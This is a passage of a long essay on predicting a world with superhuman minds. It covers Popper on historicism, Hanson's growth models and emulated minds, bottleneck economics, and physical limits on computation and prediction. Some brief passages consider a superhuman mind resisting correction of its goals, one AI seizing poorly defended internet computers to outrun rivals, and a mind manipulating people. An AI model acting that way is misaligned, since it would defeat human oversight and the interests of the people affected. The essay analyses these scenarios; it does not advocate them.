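The philosopher Karl Popper had argued long before Vinge that nobody can predict the course of history. His target was historicism, by which he meant the belief that social science can discover where history is going, as he thought Marxists claimed to have done. Popper published much of *The Poverty of Historicism* in the 1940s, but he came to think that he had shown only that historicism was a poor method. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he announced in the 1957 preface that he had since refuted it "for strictly logical reasons". The argument has five steps:

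1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no science of history that makes predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. So historicism fails, because it aims at such a science.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Anyone who could say in 1940 exactly what James Watson and Francis Crick would discover about DNA in 1953 would already have known about the double helix, so it would not have been a future discovery. Popper argued more generally that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

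This is much like the argument that an author can't write the ideas of a smarter character, and it has a similar limit. It rules out knowing the content of a discovery in advance, but people can sometimes predict that a discovery will come and what it will be good for. When John F. Kennedy proposed in 1961 to land a man on the Moon within the decade, NASA had not yet decided how to do it, but its engineers correctly expected to find a way.

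Popper thought his argument still allowed some social prediction. An economist can say what will happen under given conditions, such as a shortage if the government holds a price down. Popper excluded only forecasts of history as far as new knowledge affects it. Mises Wire mentions the objection that Marx made no unconditional forecasts and only described tendencies, in which case Popper's argument would not apply to him. The American Marxist George Novack, in *Understanding History*, complained that Popper had dismissed the whole purpose of science, which is to foresee correctly in order to act effectively. But people can act effectively on a conditional prediction. A government deciding whether to hold a price down, for example, needs to know what would happen if it did and if it didn't.

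Popper's argument applies as well to the chemists of 1850 as to any machine, so it can't explain why foresight should fail at the Singularity in particular. People have always been subject to the limit he described, and they have still made useful plans. Vinge therefore needs a separate reason to think that superhuman discoveries would be harder to foresee than human ones, and he gave two: they would come much faster, and some would be beyond our understanding. The two limits also apply to different predictions. Popper's concerns what a mind can know of its own future, so it doesn't rule out a teacher predicting what her pupils will discover next week, which she often can. Vinge's concerns what a less intelligent mind can predict about a more intelligent one, as when the pupils try to predict what their teacher will discover.

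Popper recommended that people who cannot forecast history practise "piecemeal social engineering", which means making small changes, watching for unwanted results and correcting them. In the same way, a driver in fog can follow a road she can't see the end of if she goes slowly and her brakes work. A slow transition would let people learn from mistakes they had failed to foresee, which gives Vinge a better reason to hope for one than the extra time for speculation. But if Bostrom was right that most agents have a reason to protect their goals, a superhuman mind with the wrong goal would try to prevent the correction, so people would have to find the mistake before the mind could stop them.

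## What economics can still say

An economist can predict that a price cap on bread will cause a shortage without knowing what any customer thinks about bread. Several of Vinge's critics relied on this kind of prediction. If scarcity, competition, trade and selection don't depend on the participants being human, people may be able to predict some features of a superhuman economy without understanding anyone in it.

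Some results in economics assume very little about the minds they describe. Gary Becker showed in 1962 that people will on average buy less of a good when its price rises, even if they choose at random. If shoppers each have $100 and spend a random share of it on apples, they buy 50 on average at $1 an apple but only 25 at $2, because their money buys half as many. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder let simple computer programs trade in a simulated market. The programs made random offers, limited only by a rule against trading at a loss, and still captured nearly all the possible gains from trade. These shoppers and programs are less intelligent than people, and Vinge was concerned with minds that are more intelligent. But the results come from the budget and the rules of the market, and a superhuman buyer with $100 still couldn't buy more than 50 apples at $2 each.

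Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or cook 10 meals, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. To cook a meal, the machine gives up ten reports and the person gives up only one. If she cooks a meal and trades it to the machine for five reports, both gain. Economists call this comparative advantage.

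However, the number of machines in the example is fixed. If anyone can make another machine very cheaply, the price of a meal may fall until she can't live on what she earns. Americans owned roughly 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960, although horses presumably still had a comparative advantage in something. Economic theory can therefore give good reasons to expect trade between unequal minds, but that trade may not earn the weaker party a living.

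### Does more intelligence bring faster growth?

Vinge expected smarter minds to create still smarter ones in ever less time. In his 1998 commentary, Hanson described how some people imagine this. An engineer makes herself 1% smarter, which helps her gain the next 1% slightly faster, and so on. If the first step takes a year and every step is equally hard, infinitely many steps take only 101 years in total, and her intelligence becomes infinite.

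Hanson doubted that the steps stay equally hard, because people usually make the easiest improvements first. If each step is 1% harder than the last, the engineer's gains in ability just offset the added difficulty, and she keeps improving by 1% a year. If each step is 2% harder, she slows down, and the hundredth step takes about 2.7 years.

His examples all fit the slower cases. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so the benefit of further schooling eventually declines. Average IQ scores rose greatly during the twentieth century without accelerating. Computers made chip designers more productive for decades, yet chips improved at a steady rate because the design work got harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues later estimated that doubling the density of a computer chip took more than 18 times as many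 researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

Hanson also distinguished a higher level of output from a faster rate of growth. Suppose an economy grows at 3% a year, and quicker thinking suddenly halves the cost of producing everything. Output doubles, which equals about 23 years of growth, but afterwards the economy may grow at 3% a year again. He allowed that a larger economy might innovate faster, but this had been happening for millennia, so he saw no reason for it to produce more than the historical acceleration.

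Hanson's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks an explosion follows automatically from greater intelligence. It is weaker against strong superhumanity, because everyone in his examples had an ordinary human brain, with better training or tools. We can't tell from those examples how fast difficulty would rise for a mind that could redesign its own way of thinking.

Finney and colleagues continued the argument on the mailing list. Hanson had read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up as the processors behind it get faster. He objected that growth had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much effect on growth. Finney replied that there might be a threshold, and that computers still did too little of the world's thinking to matter. Once computers had thousands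 or millions of times the total power of all human brains, the ability to solve problems might grow in proportion.

Hanson answered that even if computing power dominated the economy and kept growing at its present rate, output would double only about every two years. He wasn't sure this was fast enough for Vinge. But even this sceptical estimate was far outside human experience, because a world economy that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in a decade, compared with about 1.6-fold at the usual doubling time of fifteen years.

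### A surge, friction and a separate infrastructure

More was confident that people would build human-level AI, but he questioned how much would follow from it. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists haven't used it to produce a higher level. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He thought that even if superhuman minds came suddenly, their effects would be gradual, because the minds would need money, the cooperation of slower people and companies, and the results of experiments.

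Vaccine development illustrates his point. In January 2020 researchers at the company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of a Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised it in December, after the company had tested it on thousands of people and begun to manufacture it. A mind that could design the vaccine in one second would have saved only a few days out of eleven months. It might also have found a quicker way to test the vaccine, but that is a different problem from designing it.

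Benford's "resistive term" was a similar idea. He meant that nothing works perfectly, so any group that races ahead will suffer breakdowns and failures of power or support, and will have to protect its physical needs from an envious and outraged majority. He thought such a group might pass beyond our view intellectually, but its command of physical power would depend on dealing with the rest of us.

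Vinge disagreed with this last point. He thought it plausible that the "transcendent critters" would soon have their own infrastructure and wouldn't especially depend on those who stayed behind. Replying to Sandberg, he also predicted "instant" or "throw-away" infrastructure, so superior and easy to install that people would adopt it even where they had invested heavily in the old kind.

If Vinge was right, most of the friction More and Benford described is temporary, and the dispute is about how long it lasts. Superhuman minds would start out running on human-made chips, and a modern chip factory takes years to build and needs specialised equipment from several countries. These minds would therefore have to deal with the human economy until they could replace it. Economists would still have something familiar to study during that period, but nobody in the exchange calculated whether it would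 last weeks or decades.

In 2008 Vinge still thought the change could be extremely fast. In an essay that Gizmodo excerpted, he imagined a research group whose experiment works and transforms the world "in just a matter of hours". He mentioned the Slammer worm, malicious software that in 2003 infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about ten minutes. Because people had already built and connected those computers, Slammer is good evidence that software can take over existing machines quickly, but almost no evidence about how fast it could build new ones.

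### Three speeds of growth

Hanson did expect a sudden acceleration, though for a different reason from Vinge's. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. He found long periods of fairly steady growth, each much faster than the one before. He gave a simpler version in 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article for a magazine read by engineers:

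| Economy | Time to double | Speed relative to the previous economy |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times |

If the next change has a similar ratio, the new doubling time will be 15 years divided by 60 to 250, or about three weeks to three months. The article gives "a week to a month". Hanson may have started from a figure in his earlier paper, where his preferred model treated the industrial transition as unfinished and gave industry an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years. Dividing that by the same ratios gives about nine days to five and a half weeks.

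Both past changes also took less time than the economy had previously needed to double. Hanson calculated that if the next change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal fluctuations. Within another two years, it might grow a millionfold.

These numbers rest on two transitions and some very uncertain history. Nobody measured output before modern times, so the economic historian Brad DeLong inferred it from population estimates, which are rough for the Stone Age. The numbers also depend on the choice of curve. Hanson's preferred model implied that the next doubling time would be 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, depending on which past transition the next one resembled. A simpler model fit the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7% for the preferred model, but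 implied anything from 18 days to four years. In the introduction to his later book, *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes such predictions as "fantastic" and based on "only a few data points".

The pattern is better evidence that growth can accelerate sharply than that it will accelerate by any particular amount. Hanson therefore looked for a cause, and proposed machines with human-level intelligence. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so he argued that only something able to replace or greatly improve human labour could affect the whole economy enough to cause such an acceleration. Manufacturers could build these machines much faster than families can raise and educate workers. The machines' cost would fall with the cost of computing, which had long been falling faster than the economy grew. As computers became more widely used, people would also have more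 resources and practice for improving them.

The forecast in *Economics Of The Singularity* requires only that machines be cheap to make and do most important mental work as well as people do. It doesn't depend on how quickly machines become more intelligent or whether they ever surpass us. Hanson thus separated rapid growth from superhuman intelligence, which Vinge had treated as its cause.

On his blog, Hanson quoted Vinge's assessment of the article. Vinge thought Hanson had produced "spectacular insights" and avoided much of the weirdness by concentrating on economics, but that weirdness "necessarily leaks into the latter part of his discussion." That part describes billions of artificial people, a few millimetres tall, packed into the volume of a skyscraper.

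### From cheap copies to wages and population

*The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) is the most thorough attempt to describe a society past the point where Vinge said foresight fails. Hanson assumed that engineers could scan a human brain and run a computer model of its cells and connections. If the model were accurate enough, it would think and behave like the original person. He called it an em, short for emulation. His central result, that uploaded minds would multiply quickly, wages would fall, and total wealth would rise, had already appeared in *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994), four years before the exchange with Vinge.

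The derivation starts from the fact that ems can be copied. Once one em exists, a second needs only more hardware and a copy of the file, which includes the first one's skills and memories. Suppose it costs $2 an hour to run an em and employers pay $10 for an hour of its work. Whoever runs another copy earns a profit of $8 an hour, so investors keep making copies until the wage has fallen nearly to $2.

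Hanson gave Gizmodo a more exact rule. The wage for a job falls to the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus a share of the cost of training, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. The training share quickly becomes negligible. If training one em costs $1 million and investors make a million copies, each copy has to earn back just one dollar.

Low wages depend on competition for the job, because a single em with a unique skill could refuse to be copied for less than $9 an hour. Hanson thought about 1,000 scanned people competing for jobs, and about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, would be enough to prevent this. Almost all wages would then fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. He called such wages Malthusian, after the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued that population tends to grow until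 people earn barely enough to live on. Most people earned such wages before industrialization.

If $2 an hour is less than a human needs to survive, humans can no longer earn a living by competing with ems. Hanson expected most humans to retire comfortably on investments in the em economy, which assumes that most humans have such investments.

The number of ems grows as fast as factories can make hardware. Hanson imagined many billions, perhaps trillions. In *Brain emulation economies* (2015), he explained why this would speed up growth. Today people can build machines much faster than they can produce skilled workers, and each extra machine adds less output when workers are scarce. In a standard model with a one-third share for capital, doubling machines alone raises output by about 26%, while doubling both machines and workers doubles it. An economy that can manufacture its workers escapes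 this limit until it runs short of raw materials or land. Hanson estimated how long factories take to produce their own mass in goods, compared this with historical growth rates, and concluded that the em economy might double every few weeks.

He also derived where ems would live. When a modern city doubles in size, productivity per person rises by about 10%, but the cost of traffic congestion per person rises by 34%, which limits how large cities grow. Ems could meet in virtual reality without moving their brains, so congestion would matter less and most of them might live in a few enormous cities. They would still have a reason to live close together, because to an em that thinks a thousand times as fast as a human, a signal that travels 15 kilometres and back would seem to take a tenth of a second.

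None of this required Hanson to know what any particular em was thinking. But his descriptions of ems' marriages, religions and loyalty to colleagues did rely on ems being human. Bryan Caplan, an economist at Hanson's university, objected on Econlib (2016) that investors would copy only a tiny, carefully chosen sample of people. They would presumably choose the most "robot-like", humble workaholics with little private life, so inferences from what humans typically do would often be wrong. Hanson himself had suggested in 2008 that trillions of copies of a few very docile minds might fill the robot world. Caplan's criticism mainly affects the descriptions of daily life. It even strengthens the wage argument, since docile workers bargain less.

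The larger limitation is Hanson's assumption that nobody would understand brains well enough to reorganise them usefully beyond a few tweaks. His ems are therefore weakly superhuman. Vinge had already told the mailing list that the most conservative form of uploading would produce only weak superhumanity, so he could accept most of *The Age of Em* and still believe that nobody can foresee what strongly superhuman minds would do. Hanson expected the early em era to last a year or two of calendar time, after which "something even stranger may follow".

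### The work that remains

Bottlenecks could prevent very capable machines from causing very fast growth. Suppose that producing one unit of everything takes 100 hours of work and that machines make 90 of those hours free. People must still do the other 10. If everyone moves to that remaining work, the same total hours produce ten units instead of one. In general, if a share *s* of the necessary work becomes free and nothing can substitute for the rest, output rises at most 1/(1 − *s*) times:

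| Share of work that becomes free | Largest possible rise in output |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

This is a maximum because people may be unable to switch to the remaining work. If the last 10% is surgery and only surgeons can do it, freeing everyone else's time doesn't produce any more operations. The gain is also smaller if the machines' work takes time. If they do 90% of the work ten times as quickly, total time falls from 100 hours to 19, and output rises to about 5.3 times its original level.

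Hanson used the same reasoning in 2008 when he dismissed nanotechnology as a cause of the next great acceleration. He noted that it would mainly cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which made up less than 10% of American output. By the formula, even making that part free would raise output by at most about 11%.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) explains why bottlenecks can persist as automation advances. When machines make one kind of work very cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on it and a larger share on what remains expensive. In farming, the standard example, tractors and fertiliser made food so cheap that it now accounts for a small part of spending in rich countries, and further improvements in farming do little for total output. Growth then depends on essential work that is hard to improve.

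But a bottleneck limits how high output can go, not how quickly it gets there. A tenfold rise requires growth of 4.7% a year over fifty years, which is fast but not unprecedented, or 26% a year over ten years, which no large economy has ever achieved. The limit also rises steeply as automation nears completion. Automating 99% of work instead of 90% raises it from tenfold to a hundredfold, and automating all work removes this limit. Much of the disagreement among economists about very capable AI is therefore about the last few per cent of work and how soon machines can do it.

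### What growth economists now conclude

A simple model of explosive growth assumes that machines can do every job, including making more machines. Suppose a machine costs $100,000 and produces $50,000 a year after wear and upkeep, and its owner spends half of that on new machines. The stock of machines and their output then grow by 25% a year. If the price of a machine falls to $25,000, the same spending buys a new machine every year and output doubles annually. Economists who write about AI often use 30% a year as the threshold for "explosive" growth. If machines also take over the research that makes machines cheaper, the growth rate can keep rising.

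Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* presents an early version of such a model. At first computers do only the jobs in which they have the greatest advantage, which makes the remaining human work more valuable and raises wages. Eventually they do most jobs, and wages can fall as fast as computer prices. With conservative assumptions, growth in the model rises from 4.3% a year to roughly the rate at which computing improves, about 40%.

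In March 2025, Epoch AI, an institute that studies AI trends, released a more detailed model called GATE. In the model, investment in chips and software increases computing power, which increases the share of tasks that AI can do, and the extra output pays for more investment. With the default settings, economic growth becomes far faster than any on record, even before AI can do every task.

The economist Pascual Restrepo reached a related conclusion in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He distinguished "bottleneck" work, without which growth would eventually stall, from "supplementary" work, which the economy can do without. If AI can in principle do everything, then as computing power grows the economy automates all the bottleneck work, though it may leave some supplementary work to people. Output then grows with computing power. A person's wage approaches the value of the computing power needed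 to replace her, and workers' share of income approaches zero. This wage rule closely resembles Hanson's but doesn't involve copied brains.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti reached a much less dramatic conclusion in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They estimated how much past American growth came from replacing slowly improving people with rapidly improving machines, then projected the process forward. In their model, automation speeds up growth over the next 75 years, but output is only about 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would be without the acceleration. People continue to do some essential tasks, and these "weak links" limit total output.

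The two groups mostly agree about the logic. In Restrepo's model the weak links disappear because he assumes AI can do all the work, while in Jones and Tonetti's they disappear slowly because the projection is based on the history of automation. That history is a poor guide to the pace if AI takes over tasks much faster than earlier machines did. Economists can't learn from growth theory whether it will, because that depends on what the machines will be able to do.

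Wages are also less certain than *The Age of Em* suggests. If the share of income that goes to workers fell from 60% to 1%, the average worker would still earn about two-thirds more if total output rose a hundredfold, but about 83% less if it rose only tenfold. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) explains how the second outcome could happen. The world's supply of computing power doubles every few years, but doubling the American railway network would be a monumental task. AI workers might therefore multiply much faster than the railways, buildings and equipment they need, so each additional worker would add less output. Hanson, by contrast, expected factories to produce workers and other capital together. Growth would then be faster, but in his account copying workers would still drive wages down.

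Economists' forecasts for the same technology thus range from a few per cent of extra output by 2040 to doublings every few weeks. That range is too wide to plan around, but economics still allows some conclusions. If we learned that machines could do 95% of necessary work and that nothing could replace the rest, we would know from the formula that output could rise at most twentyfold. Strong unknowability implies that no such inference is possible once superhuman minds are doing the work.

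### Many owners or one

Hanson's conclusions about wages and human retirement require many competing agents, enforceable property rights and fairly stable goals. He acknowledged some of these assumptions. *The Age of Em* assumes competitive markets with little regulation, and Hanson granted that strong global coordination to restrict copying could keep wages higher, though he thought the necessary surveillance would be hard to manage.

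Property rights would matter most to the retired humans, who would own a share of an economy they could no longer run or defend. Hanson argued that the ems would protect humans' property with the same institutions that they used to keep the peace among themselves. That gives the powerful a reason to respect property in general, but they can still make exceptions. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land. The army removed the Cherokee anyway in 1838, and white Americans kept their property rights.

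Goals matter because a mind that can edit its own wishes could stop wanting whatever it can't afford, leaving an economist little basis for predicting what it will buy. Hanson's answer since 1994 had been that minds that stop wanting to live and work leave fewer copies, so selection produces a population of minds that want both, even when life is hard or short. This answer also depends on competition.

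The merging minds that Vinge imagined raise a different difficulty. Trade needs at least two parties, and if two traders can join their minds and then separate in different proportions, it is unclear who owes what to whom. Vinge remarked in his replies that arguments from economic return would have to consider "just who (or what) is getting the economic return." Economists have some experience of this problem, since companies often merge and divide and courts decide who inherits the debts, but the people behind a company keep their identities when it merges or divides.

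Yudkowsky disputed the assumption that there would be many competitors. In late 2008, he and Hanson debated in a long series of blog posts whether one AI could improve itself so rapidly that it outgrew the rest of the world combined. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects these posts.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that plans to secretly use a set of tools to improve those same tools until it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used them. Yet the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools,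 and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson then listed factors that help one competitor get far ahead, such as early wins that make later wins easier, or quality that depends on a few crucial choices. Leaks of information and shared standards make such a lead harder to gain. He thought farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier innovations mainly because information leaked more easily, and he expected this to continue.

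Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added some of his own. The most important was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Engelbart's mouse helped his engineers a little but didn't change their brains, whereas an AI that improved its own thinking would use the better thinking to make the next improvement. Yudkowsky believed that this, together with cumulative advantage, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. He also suggested that one AI might seize the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs, so its rivals would never get the resources to compete. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

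Yudkowsky's argument considerably weakens the lesson of Engelbart. If a project needs thousands of small insights from a large community, an AI that can run a million copies of itself may be able to supply the community. But copies of one mind may all overlook the same things, and, as More pointed out, they would still have to wait for the results of experiments. Yudkowsky also complained that Hanson's growth equations covered machines with human-equivalent skills but not machines smarter than every human. This complaint seems right, and it also applies to most newer models, since they treat AI as a very large supply of ordinary work.

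If a single agent came to control everything, there would be no wages in Hanson's sense, because nobody would compete for its jobs. It could run trillions of copies in comfort or none at all. No rival would eliminate it for inefficiency, so selection would not keep its goals ordinary. Humans would keep whatever property it allowed them.

Scarcity would remain in a world with superhuman intelligence. In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich, while helping a plywood factory divide work among its machines, found that the best plan implies something like a price for each scarce resource, even when nobody buys or sells it. Suppose a single ruling agent has a fixed supply of energy and divides it between computing and building telescopes. If one more unit of energy would serve its goal better in computing, it should move energy there until an extra unit would be equally valuable in either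 use. We could therefore expect a competent agent to avoid obvious waste, whatever it wanted, but we couldn't work out how many telescopes it would build without knowing its goal. Bottlenecks would also limit what it could build. Even if nine-tenths of the work of building a telescope required no resources, the agent would still have to find resources for the rest.

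## What physics and computation rule out

Economic predictions about superhuman minds can fail if one agent takes control of everything or if the minds change their own desires. Physical laws would hold in either case. Benford remarked in 1998 that anyone who passed through the Singularity still couldn't fly faster than light. Nielsen based an argument on the same idea.

He was answering people who say that superhuman minds will do anything the laws of physics allow, so prediction is pointless. He called this view the "Defeatist Hypothesis". Even if the premise is true, he replied, nobody has worked out everything the laws allow and forbid. People can discover more of those limits without knowing which machines will reach them.

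### Limits that need no blueprint

Nielsen began with Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity, in which observers who move relative to each other can disagree about which of two distant events came first. If somebody could send a signal faster than light, some observers would see it arrive before it left. With a relay on a fast enough ship, the sender could receive an answer before asking the question. Physicists have no evidence that anyone can send messages into the past, so faster-than-light signalling is very probably impossible, whether by radio, laser or something nobody has invented.

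Established physics can also imply limits that nobody has noticed yet. In 1982 two groups of researchers noticed that quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states, and the proof uses only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. Suppose a machine correctly copies 0 as 00 and 1 as 11. If you feed it a superposition, a state that combines 0 and 1, quantum mechanics makes it produce a combination of 00 and 11. Two real copies of the superposition would also contain 01 and 10, so the machine has failed to copy it.

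Engineers already use the no-cloning theorem to protect secret keys. They send a key as a series of quantum states, which an eavesdropper can't copy without disturbing them, however intelligent she is. But in 2010 Lars Lydersen and colleagues showed that an eavesdropper could defeat two commercial systems by shining bright light into the detectors. The attack worked because the equipment didn't behave as its designers had assumed, not because the theorem was false.

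Nielsen's other main example, Succinct Circuit Value, came from computer science. A logic circuit is a network of simple parts, each of which turns one or two bits into another bit. Given the whole circuit and its inputs, a computer can easily find the output by going through the parts in order. In Succinct Circuit Value, the computer receives only a short description from which it can work out how each part connects to the others. If each part has a label of 300 bits, there can be 2³⁰⁰ parts, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Computer scientists have proved that the work grows roughly exponentially with the length of the description in the worst cases, so no method can solve the problem efficiently in general. Nielsen overstated this result by saying that the proof also covers quantum computers. Experts expect the problem to be hard for quantum computers too, but nobody has proved it.

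Many of the most important questions of this kind are still open. For example, nobody knows whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. If we had an answer, we would know something about all future computers, including any that superhuman minds build or run on.

Vinge largely accepted Nielsen's examples. He had once suggested that after the Singularity, any goal might be attainable if a human could state it and somebody could measure success objectively. He now agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that were unattainable, though he thought extreme successes were still possible. That concession is hard to reconcile with calling the post-Singularity world "completely unknowable", because it identifies some things superhuman minds will never do.

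### What a watt and a kilogram can compute

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer found the minimum energy needed to erase information. To erase a bit, a computer sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. The lost information ends up as heat in the surroundings, at least *kT* ln 2 per bit, where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives the value at room temperature as 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one watt allows at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures a second. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, according to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), and that much power would allow at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

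Present machines are far from this limit, though how far depends on what one counts. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) says a logic gate typically gives off 10⁵ times the minimum heat, while *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) puts modern computers at about 10⁹ times the minimum. *Photons = Tokens* estimates that a language model uses about 10¹⁹ times the minimum energy to produce a word fragment, but its minimum covers only the roughly 12 bits of output and leaves out the arithmetic used to choose the fragment.

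A superhuman mind could also get around Landauer's limit on the energy needed to erase information. At three degrees above absolute zero, roughly the temperature of deep space, a joule can erase a hundred times as many bits as at room temperature, though on Earth refrigeration would use up the energy saved. More importantly, Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle carry out any computation without erasing anything, by using only steps that can be run backwards.

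*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes a physical limit on how fast a machine could improve itself. It uses the available power to bound the number of bits the machine can erase, then multiplies that by the most capability the machine can gain per bit. But nobody knows how to measure capability gained per bit for a mind that redesigns its own thinking.

A different limit applies even to reversible steps. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (*Nature*, 2000), Lloyd calculated the maximum speed of a one-kilogram computer. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy *E* needs at least π*ħ*/2*E* seconds to change from one distinguishable state to another, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant. So it can perform at most 2*E*/π*ħ* operations a second. By *E* = *mc*², a kilogram contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives a maximum of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations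 a second.

The computer's design does not affect this total. If engineers divide the energy among ten times as many logic gates, each gate runs at a tenth of the speed. Lloyd said in Science News' *Going to digital extremes* that the limit would hold for vacuum tubes, transistors or quarks.

Nobody is likely to build a computer that reaches Lloyd's limit. It would have to turn all its matter into energy, and Lloyd compared the contents of its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made very few errors, removing them would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's entire output. Lloyd estimated that ordinary matter storing one bit per atomic nucleus could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. In a passage that Clark (2000) quoted on a mailing list, Lloyd noted that his limit was 40 orders of magnitude above the computers of the time. Closing that gap would take 250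 years at the rate of Moore's law, a trend he thought highly unlikely to last.

Even such a remote limit can test a forecast. Kurzweil predicted that civilisation would perform 10⁶⁰ calculations a second in 2099. If each calculation takes at least one operation, this would require at least 10²⁰ kilograms of ordinary matter computing at Lloyd's rate, more than a third of the mass of the asteroid Vesta. To meet that date, civilisation would have to convert a large asteroid into computers or learn to compute with matter in a much more extreme state. Both are physically possible, but the first would require mining as well as better chips.

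Succinct Circuit Value would be hard even for Lloyd's fastest machine, which would need about 10³² years to go through 2³⁰⁰ parts one at a time.

### Signals at the speed of light

Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth's surface. People barely notice a delay that short on the telephone. But to a mind running a million times faster than ours, like Vinge's imagined prisoner, it would seem like about 18 and a half hours, and a reply would take at least a day and a half. Light travels about a third more slowly in glass fibre, which raises the one-way wait to about 28 hours. A message to the Moon would seem to take two weeks.

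A mind spread over the planet must therefore either coordinate its distant parts slowly or let each part make most decisions alone. Even in Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, which is ten centimetres across, a signal takes about ten billion times as long to cross it as a bit takes to flip.

This limits the minds that Vinge imagined merging at high bandwidth. Bandwidth is the amount of information that arrives each second, and engineers can increase it by adding channels. The delay depends on distance, so adding channels doesn't shorten it. Two fast minds on opposite sides of the Earth could send each other entire libraries, but each would experience a day and a half before the other's reply arrived, and its opinions could change in that time.

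### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Physical laws also limit what superhuman minds can foresee. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces of nature and the position of everything in it, and so could see the future as clearly as the past. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses chaos theory to rebut this idea. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so a forecaster who knows the present almost exactly can still know almost nothing about the future. Weather simulations have become very good at forecasting a few days ahead, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate.

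Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, worked through a simpler example for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. A ball rolls without friction among three round discs, which stand at the corners of a triangle. If the ball is a small distance *d* off its expected path, it hits a disc of radius *R* at a slightly different place, where the angle of the surface differs by at least *d*/*R*. The ball's new direction is then off by twice that difference. Once the ball has crossed the gap *L* to the next disc, the error is at least 2*L*/*R* times as large. Heninger took a radius of 2 centimetres and a gap of 5 centimetres, so the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce.

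An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the size of an atom, grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a disc, so a ball that should have hit the middle of the next disc may miss it completely. Someone who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces, and making her instruments a million times more precise adds only eight or nine.

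Heninger concluded that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, because quantum mechanics prevents anyone from knowing the ball's position accurately enough to go further. The exact number is doubtful. The uncertainty principle alone would allow about 22 bounces for an 80-gram ball, although the random motion of atoms in the ball and discs would probably spoil the prediction sooner. Still, no mind could predict 50 bounces, because it would lack the necessary information and could not get it by thinking.

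A superhuman mind might still predict the statistics of a chaotic system, such as how long the ball usually stays among the discs. It may also be able to predict much better than humans do before it reaches the limits of prediction. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* accepts that these limits exist but finds no reason to think that humans are close to them. In one forecasting tournament, the best participants predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away.

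Some limits on prediction may protect people. Heninger and Johnson thought that chaos in the brain probably makes important parts of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superhuman mind to manipulate someone precisely over a long period. They left the question open because nobody knows how chaotic the brain as a whole is.

But an agent can often control something it can't predict. Heninger himself noted that professional pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the table. They catch the ball with the flippers, then aim it at a ramp that scores many points and returns it to them. A commenter in the online discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objected that the calculation therefore doesn't limit skill at the game. The commenter also pointed to fusion reactors, in which fast control systems hold a chaotic plasma that would otherwise escape within milliseconds.

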